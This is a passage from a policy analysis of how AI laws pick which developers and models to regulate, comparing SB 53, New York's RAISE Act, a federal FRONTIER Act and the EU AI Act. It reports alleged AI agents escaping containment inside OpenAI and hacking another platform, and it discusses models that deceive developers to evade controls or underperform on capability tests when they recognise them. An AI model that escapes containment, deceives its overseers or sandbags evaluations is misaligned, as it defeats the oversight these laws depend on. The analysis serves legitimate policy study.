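| RAISE Act as first signed | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model | Over $100 million of compute for frontier models | No limit |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million of revenue, with affiliates | Last calendar year |
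| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10^26 operations | Over $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending, with affiliates | Last 36 months |

The state laws are less developer-based than they look, because most of their duties still concern frontier models. A large developer's safety framework has to cover only its models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, GPT-4.5 makes OpenAI a frontier developer, but OpenAI's framework doesn't have to cover GPT-5, which scored higher but used less training compute. The weaker model with the biological knowledge could be exempt for the same reason.

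### Federal attempts to replace the state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the agencies need a court to block the law or Congress to override it.

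In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft's wording could displace all three state frontier laws. In July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced part of the plan separately as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

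That bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets. States could still regulate the companies that deploy AI and the people who use it, so the choice of what to regulate would also determine which government may act.

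The FRONTIER Act was still with House committees in September (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from that month would also override state laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models. The state laws still stood when AEI reviewed them in late October. SB 53 therefore remains in force, and the RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, unless Congress or a court intervenes first.

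### Models that only the company uses

Leading AI companies have stronger models than the ones they have released. Employees may use such a model for months to write code, run experiments and train its successor. A duty that begins when a company puts a model on the market doesn't cover this earlier use, and it never begins if the company decides not to sell the model.

In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in a San Francisco court in November, four advocacy groups allege that hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI in July, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform. They say OpenAI discovered this only days later. If the allegations are true, no customer caused the harm, and a rule about product releases would have missed it.

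Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses it internally until September and then sells it. In both Europe and the two states, the company would have some duties before September:

| Stage | EU AI Act, model above 10^25 | SB 53 and RAISE Act, large developer with a model above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of training | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold | No notice of the particular run |
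| Internal use, January to September | Systemic-risk duties over the model's whole lifecycle, if the company means to sell it | A framework that covers internal use, and summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Release in September | Evaluations and documentation must be ready | Transparency report |
| If the company never releases it | Unclear | The internal-use duties continue |

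The last row is unclear in Europe because the Act's articles and its preamble support different answers. The Act's definition of a provider of a general-purpose model depends on placing the model on the market, and an AI company could claim the exclusion for research and prototyping for most of its internal work. Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes under certain conditions, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission could rely on that sentence, but a recital can't create a duty that the articles leave out.

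The state laws deal with internal use more directly but don't require much. New York's amended text requires large developers to send summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, and to review their assessments before using a model "extensively" internally. The company decides what counts as extensive. Smaller frontier developers have no internal-use duties except to report incidents.

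New York's first version was stronger. It prohibited any deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it defined deployment to include the developer's own use of a model, except for developing or evaluating that model. Those exceptions arguably did not cover using a model to build its successor. The final version omits the prohibition and defines deployment only as making a model available to others.

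The definition of an incident is just as important, because a law can regulate the right company and still not require it to report the events the law was meant to reveal. If the allegations about OpenAI are true, New York's final law might not require a report of a similar event, because it counts loss of control only when someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A company would also have to report a model that deceived it to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts any loss of control of a frontier model. It would also let the Commerce Secretary temporarily suspend a model's internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

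### Subsidiaries, spin-offs and sales

A company might try to avoid a revenue or spending threshold by splitting into smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can disregard a sham company, labour law can treat several firms as one employer, and bank regulators look for common control. They also expect any such attempt to be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

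This argument is persuasive for a simple subsidiary. New York counts the revenue of anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a parent with it. If a group with $20 billion in revenue moves its laboratory into a new company with no sales, the law still adds their revenues together. It also treats a group of persons "acting in concert" as one person, which should help if two firms train a model together.

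A spin-off is a harder case. Suppose the group sells 70 percent of the laboratory to scattered investors but remains its only cloud supplier and largest customer. The laboratory has $200 million in revenue of its own. New York's law doesn't define control, so the two companies could argue that the group no longer controls the laboratory, even though the research continues as before.

The federal bill defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary", so a literal reading could exclude a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. A court might well correct this drafting flaw, but New York's wording, "directly or indirectly", avoids it.

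The gap is wider when a developer sells the model itself. The first version of New York's law made the buyer responsible if it acquired all the rights to a frontier model. The final version dropped that clause and defines a frontier developer by who trained the model. A buyer that has trained no models could therefore own and run a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer, while the seller would remain one.

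### Newcomers and open weights

Neither state law covers a newcomer that trains a capable model with 3 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous the model is, and the newcomer would probably also spend too little to meet the $1 billion trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about this kind of gap than about evasion. They suggest a separate company-based regime if only a manageable number of firms behind the frontier pose a particular risk, but admit they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread widely. In that case they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and they argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules.

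The states' rules take time to catch up with a fast-growing developer. If a frontier developer launches its first product in February 2027 and earns $2 billion by December, it stays in the states' lighter tier until 1 January 2028. The federal bill would reassess the developer every month, using the previous three years. But a laboratory that spends billions and earns almost nothing would still fall outside the bill's heavier tiers, because a company must pass both the revenue and the spending tests.

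When a developer publishes a model's weights, its duties apply mainly to the decision to release them. The federal bill therefore treats releasing an existing model's weights as a substantial modification, which requires a new transparency report. In New York, people who download the model and change it don't become frontier developers unless they use more than 10^26 operations themselves. As in the EU, someone who removes the safeguards therefore has no duties as a developer.

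### Governments and foreign companies

New York's law covers only a "nongovernmental" person, so a government laboratory could train the same model as a private company and have no duties under the law. The law also exempts accredited universities in the state for academic research, along with Empire AI, a public research consortium. A private contractor that trains a model for the government would still be a frontier developer, but the law excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

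New York's law could in principle cover foreign companies. It applies if a frontier model is developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so it could reach a Chinese developer with enough revenue whose model runs on a server in Manhattan. The state would have difficulty collecting a $1 million penalty from a company with no American assets. The law does not cover a foreign company that uses its model only in its own country, although an attack by that model could still reach New York over the internet.

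### Why the law still needs to look at models

A government that wants to regulate frontier companies needs a way to identify them. Revenue alone is not enough, since supermarket chains and airlines also earn more than $500 million a year. Spending on AI is a better criterion, but it could also include a carmaker that spends $2 billion on driving software without building anything like a general model.

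Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition would probably exclude the carmaker, because it covers research expressly or foreseeably aimed at broad intellectual ability. Officials would have to examine what kind of model a company is building and why, so the test would still depend partly on the model. The federal bill can use a simpler definition of AI spending because its compute threshold already excludes most companies like the carmaker. Its definition includes spending on safety evaluations, which gives a developer spending just under $1 billion a small reason to do fewer of them.

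A law could identify companies by the dangerous abilities of their models instead, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities. Compute is an imperfect proxy, but a developer can't avoid knowing roughly how much it used.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a compromise that uses models only to identify which companies to regulate. Once a developer had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations, the law would cover all its risky conduct, including its smaller models, its security and its internal research. The rules would then cover GPT-5 again, and they would still cover a company whose AI found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute. But they would not cover another company that copied that method and had never crossed the threshold.

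## Combining units in one rule, and testing it on a worked case

With a compute threshold, developers know early whether they have duties, but capable models can fall below it. Legislators and researchers have therefore proposed additional tests to catch models that the threshold misses. These tests usually leave companies less sure of their duties, and most take effect only after a model exists.

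### Designating a model below the threshold

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission decide to move a model into the stricter tier even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which begin with parameters, training data and compute, as Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* shows. Other criteria include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

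The Act gives these criteria no weights and calls for an "overall assessment", according to the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. A developer whose model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train therefore can't calculate whether the Commission will designate the model. Until the Commission does, the developer doesn't have to notify anyone or meet the stricter duties. After designation, it must meet all of them. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must also wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and it must give new reasons for the request.

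The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model so far. One secondary website claimed there were three designations in May 2026, but the Commission mentioned none in its announcements about enforcement in July and about the panel in November. The Commission appointed the panel only in June, and on 23 November the experts were still working out the scope of their first tasks, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Their most visible contribution has been to suggest questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which models escaped containment. Those companies' leading models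 come under the stricter rules without designation.

Delay matters most for open-weight models. If the Commission took six months to designate a downloadable model, thousands of people would already have copied it by the time the developer had to assess its risks.

### Counting users

Some harms depend on how many people use a model rather than on how capable it is. If a chatbot leaves one user in a thousand with a false belief about vaccines, it misleads ten people when it has 10,000 users and 30,000 when it has 30 million. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, discusses this kind of risk, concentrating on political, social and cultural bias. It accepts that wide use alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

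Annex XIII already sets a threshold for reach, under which the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. That presumption settles only one of the criteria, so it doesn't automatically put the model in the stricter tier.

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote, because otherwise nearly everyone on the internet would count. Each month, companies would report how many people had sent a given model more than a set number of requests. For services without user accounts, they would count internet addresses instead.

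Many people use a model through another company's product, so an app with two million users may appear in the model developer's records as a single customer. Under the study's proposal, the app's operator would have to report its own users, and an official would add up the figures for each model. Some people would be counted twice, though according to the study the effect would probably be small. Download counts and surveys are poor substitutes, since a download doesn't show how many people use the copy and most people don't know which model version they are using.

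The study puts the likely reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies, and the likely trigger for the stricter tier in the millions. It does not settle whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

A reach test is fairly easy to apply to a company that runs a popular chatbot, but it gives much less certainty to the developer of an open model, whose status would depend on reports from other companies and might change from month to month. The test also works only after release, because a model has no users to count before then. And it doesn't cover a dangerous model with few users, such as one that forty military units run on their own computers.

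### Testing what a model can do

A legislator could instead base duties on test results. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes combining two kinds of test. General capability tests would measure how close a model is to the frontier, and safety tests would check for particular dangers, such as help with a cyberattack. A model with mediocre general scores can still be dangerous in one field, and a highly capable model may pose little risk.

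Thorough safety tests are expensive because they need specialists, such as biologists for questions about pathogens. Vanschoren would therefore require them only for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields. This limits the cost but brings back part of the original problem, since a weak general model with one dangerous skill might never get these tests unless its developer declared a risky purpose.

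The available tests are also uneven. One survey that Vanschoren cites collected 144 safety evaluations, many of which cover only a narrow aspect of safety. Tests of hacking are quite mature, while tests of harmful manipulation are at an early stage. A developer can't be sure before training how its model will score, so it may spend millions of dollars before learning which rules apply.

A more basic problem is that a model may perform differently when tested. Suppose a law applies to any model that solves at least 100 of 200 hacking tasks. A model that could solve 140 solves only 90 in the official test, so the law doesn't apply to it. The testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. The developer may have trained it to fail on tasks that look like the test. Or the model may have recognised the test and held back without being asked to.

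Secret questions help if a developer has prepared the model for known ones, and some test makers already mix public and private questions. Secret questions help less if the model can recognise a test even when the questions are new. Testers could also fine-tune the model on a few similar tasks. If its score then jumped from 90 to 140, it probably had most of the ability already, because so few examples are unlikely to have taught it that much.

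This makes a low score weaker evidence than a high one. A model that breaks into a test computer has shown that it can, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have it and not use it. A careful drafter would let a high score bring a model under a rule but hesitate to let a low score exempt one. The EU's procedure for disputing the compute threshold has this weakness, since a provider can offer test results as evidence that its model belongs outside the stricter tier. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can at least ask for access to a model and evaluate it, though it prefers to begin with talks.

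### Passing duties along the supply chain

Rules can also require each company in the chain to help the next. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it a description of its intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and the origin of its training data. The European Commission says the provider must supply this description without being asked and keep it up to date. Since August 2026, companies that build on a model have had a channel for reporting a provider that breaks the rules.

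This is useful because no single company knows everything. But each company still depends on the honesty of the one before it, and any update to the model can make the next company's documents wrong until that company revises them.

Information can also fail to pass along this chain. Providers of open models below the stricter tier don't have to supply these documents, so a company that downloads such a model has to work with whatever the developer chose to publish. The EU's documentation duty for models also only requires developers to inform customers. Customers have no general duty to report errors back, so a developer may never hear that its model keeps mistaking buses for troop carriers.

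### A company that sells targeting software

Suppose a company in an EU country had $80 million in revenue last year. It downloads an open-weight model that an American laboratory trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The fine-tuning runs on 256 rented H100 chips in Finland, takes about 23 days at 40 percent utilisation, and costs roughly $280,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

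The company sells the result to its own country's army. The software runs on a computer on the ground and controls small drones that carry two kilograms of explosive for up to 20 kilometres. Soldiers mark out an area, the software ranks the vehicles it finds there, and a drone attacks the top-ranked one without anyone approving the strike.

| Rule | Does it apply? | To whom? | Why? |
|---|---|---|---|
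| Missile Technology Control Regime | No | Nobody | The drones are far below 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres |
| September 2026 elements (not binding) | Yes | The government | The drones and software together can identify, select and attack targets without an operator |
| Legal review of new weapons (Article 36) | Yes | The government | It is acquiring a new weapon and has joined the protocol |
| Duty to verify targets (Article 57) | Yes | Those who plan or order attacks | The duty covers every attack |
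| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | No | Nobody | The buyer is not the US Defense Department |
| EU rules for high-risk AI systems | No | Nobody | The use is exclusively military |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | The American laboratory | Its model is above 10^23 FLOP, and the company added only 5 percent |
| EU stricter tier | No | Nobody | The model is below 10^25 FLOP and the Commission has not designated it |
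| American rule on rented chips | No | Nobody | The company has no Chinese parent |
| California and New York laws | No | Nobody | Neither developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | No | Nobody | Neither developer spends $1 billion on AI research |

The last row assumes that the laboratory is fairly small, which is plausible because the computing for a 4 × 10^24 FLOP run costs under $6 million at the same prices.

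The company that taught the model to choose targets has no duty under any of these rules. The laboratory has to publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy, neither of which has much to do with drones. The government has nearly all the duties that concern the weapon, but its lawyers need information that only the company and the laboratory have. The government could use the purchase contract to require the company to share its information, but it has no such contract with the laboratory.

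The company's exemption from the EU's model rules also depends on knowing how much compute the laboratory used. The line is a third of the original 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1.3 × 10^24, and the company's 2 × 10^23 is far below it. If the company could neither learn nor estimate the laboratory's figure, the fallback line of about 3.3 × 10^22 would apply, and the company would become a provider because it used six times that amount. To avoid this, it only needs good evidence that the original training took more than 6 × 10^23 FLOP, three times its own compute. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, that means training on at least 2.7 trillion tokens, which should be possible to show for most recent models of that size.

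### Changing one fact at a time

The next table changes one fact in the example and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | What stops applying | What starts applying |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer is civilian | The September 2026 elements, the weapons review and the duty to verify targets | EU rules for AI systems, with heavy duties only for listed uses |
| A person approves each strike | Probably the September 2026 elements, for those attacks | Nothing |
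| The original model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP | The EU's exemptions for open models | The EU's stricter tier and the state laws, for the laboratory |
| The company has $1 billion in revenue | Nothing | Nothing |

If the buyer is civilian, the AI Act's treatment of the software depends on how the buyer uses it. If a farm cooperative uses it to find weeds and steer spraying drones, the Act covers the system but probably doesn't treat it as high-risk. If the police use it to match faces in drone footage against a list of suspects, it is high-risk, and the company will have the provider's duties from 2 December 2027. The drones might also come under aviation safety law, which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended together with the AI Act.

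Adding human approval changes the legal position more than the software. An officer clicks to confirm the top-ranked vehicle, so the government can argue that a person chose the specific target and the time. The model still makes the same mistakes, and the weapons review and the duty to verify targets still apply. Any duty to test autonomous weapons before they enter service should also still apply if soldiers can switch off the approval step in a menu.

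With a larger original model, the laboratory gets several new duties and the company gets none. The laboratory enters the EU's stricter tier and becomes a frontier developer in California and New York. The one-third line rises to about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the company's fine-tuning, which is now only 0.1 percent of the original compute. Even if the laboratory kept the figure secret, the fallback line for a model with systemic risk would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still more than the company used. The same fine-tuning could therefore make the company a provider when it modifies the weaker model but not when it modifies the stronger one. This difference is hard to defend, although the laboratory's own assessment of the stronger model covers some of the risk.

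Revenue has no effect by itself. The company's revenue exceeds the states' $500 million threshold, but that threshold matters only for a company that has trained a frontier model. Revenue of $1 billion wouldn't change the result for the laboratory either, as long as its model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the laboratory had both that revenue and a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it would be a large frontier developer and would have to publish and follow a safety framework. A drafter should also test changes to two facts together, because changing one at a time would miss this effect.

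The chip rule doesn't apply in any of these cases, even if the company has a Chinese parent, because 256 H100s have only about a third of the computing power required for it to apply.

### Four steps for testing a draft

Suppose a legislator tries to close the gap shown in the example by writing, "Anyone who sells software designed to select military targets must test it and give the buyer the results." Going through four steps would show most of the problems with that sentence.

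1. **List known harms and harmless cases.** The draft covers the company's software, with or without an approval button. It misses a general chatbot that staff officers use to rank targets, because nobody designed the chatbot for that, and it misses software that an army writes for itself, because nobody sells it. It might also catch a training simulator that never touches a real weapon. A better version would cover anyone who supplies or adapts software knowing that an armed force will use its output to choose real targets, and it would say that supplying includes making software for one's own forces.
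2. **Look for the cheapest redesign that escapes.** Under the first version, the company could call its product "terrain analysis" and let the army connect it to the drones. If the tests cost $200,000 and a new brochure costs $5,000, some companies will print the brochure. The word "knowing" makes this harder, since the contract names the buyer, but a company could sell through a dealer and avoid asking where the software goes. The drafter could answer that by requiring sellers of software that ranks objects in drone footage to ask about its final use.
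3. **Name who must comply, and check that they can.** The company can test its own model, but it may lack realistic footage from the battlefield. The army has the footage and may want to keep it secret. The rule could make the army run the final test on its own premises and make the company fix what it finds. The laboratory that trained the original model would be a poor choice for either job, because it may not know that the product exists.
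4. **Fix a review date and a fallback power.** The Commission has to review the AI Act's list of high-risk uses every year, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but it has no such date for changing the compute threshold. The draft needs a date, and a default that takes effect if officials miss it.

The fallback power should let officials add a product that the definition missed. To limit uncertainty, the law could give officials 60 days to decide, let the company respond, and make the decision expire after a year unless officials renew it. Officials should also have to publish their reasons, so that companies with similar products can tell whether those products are likely to be added too.
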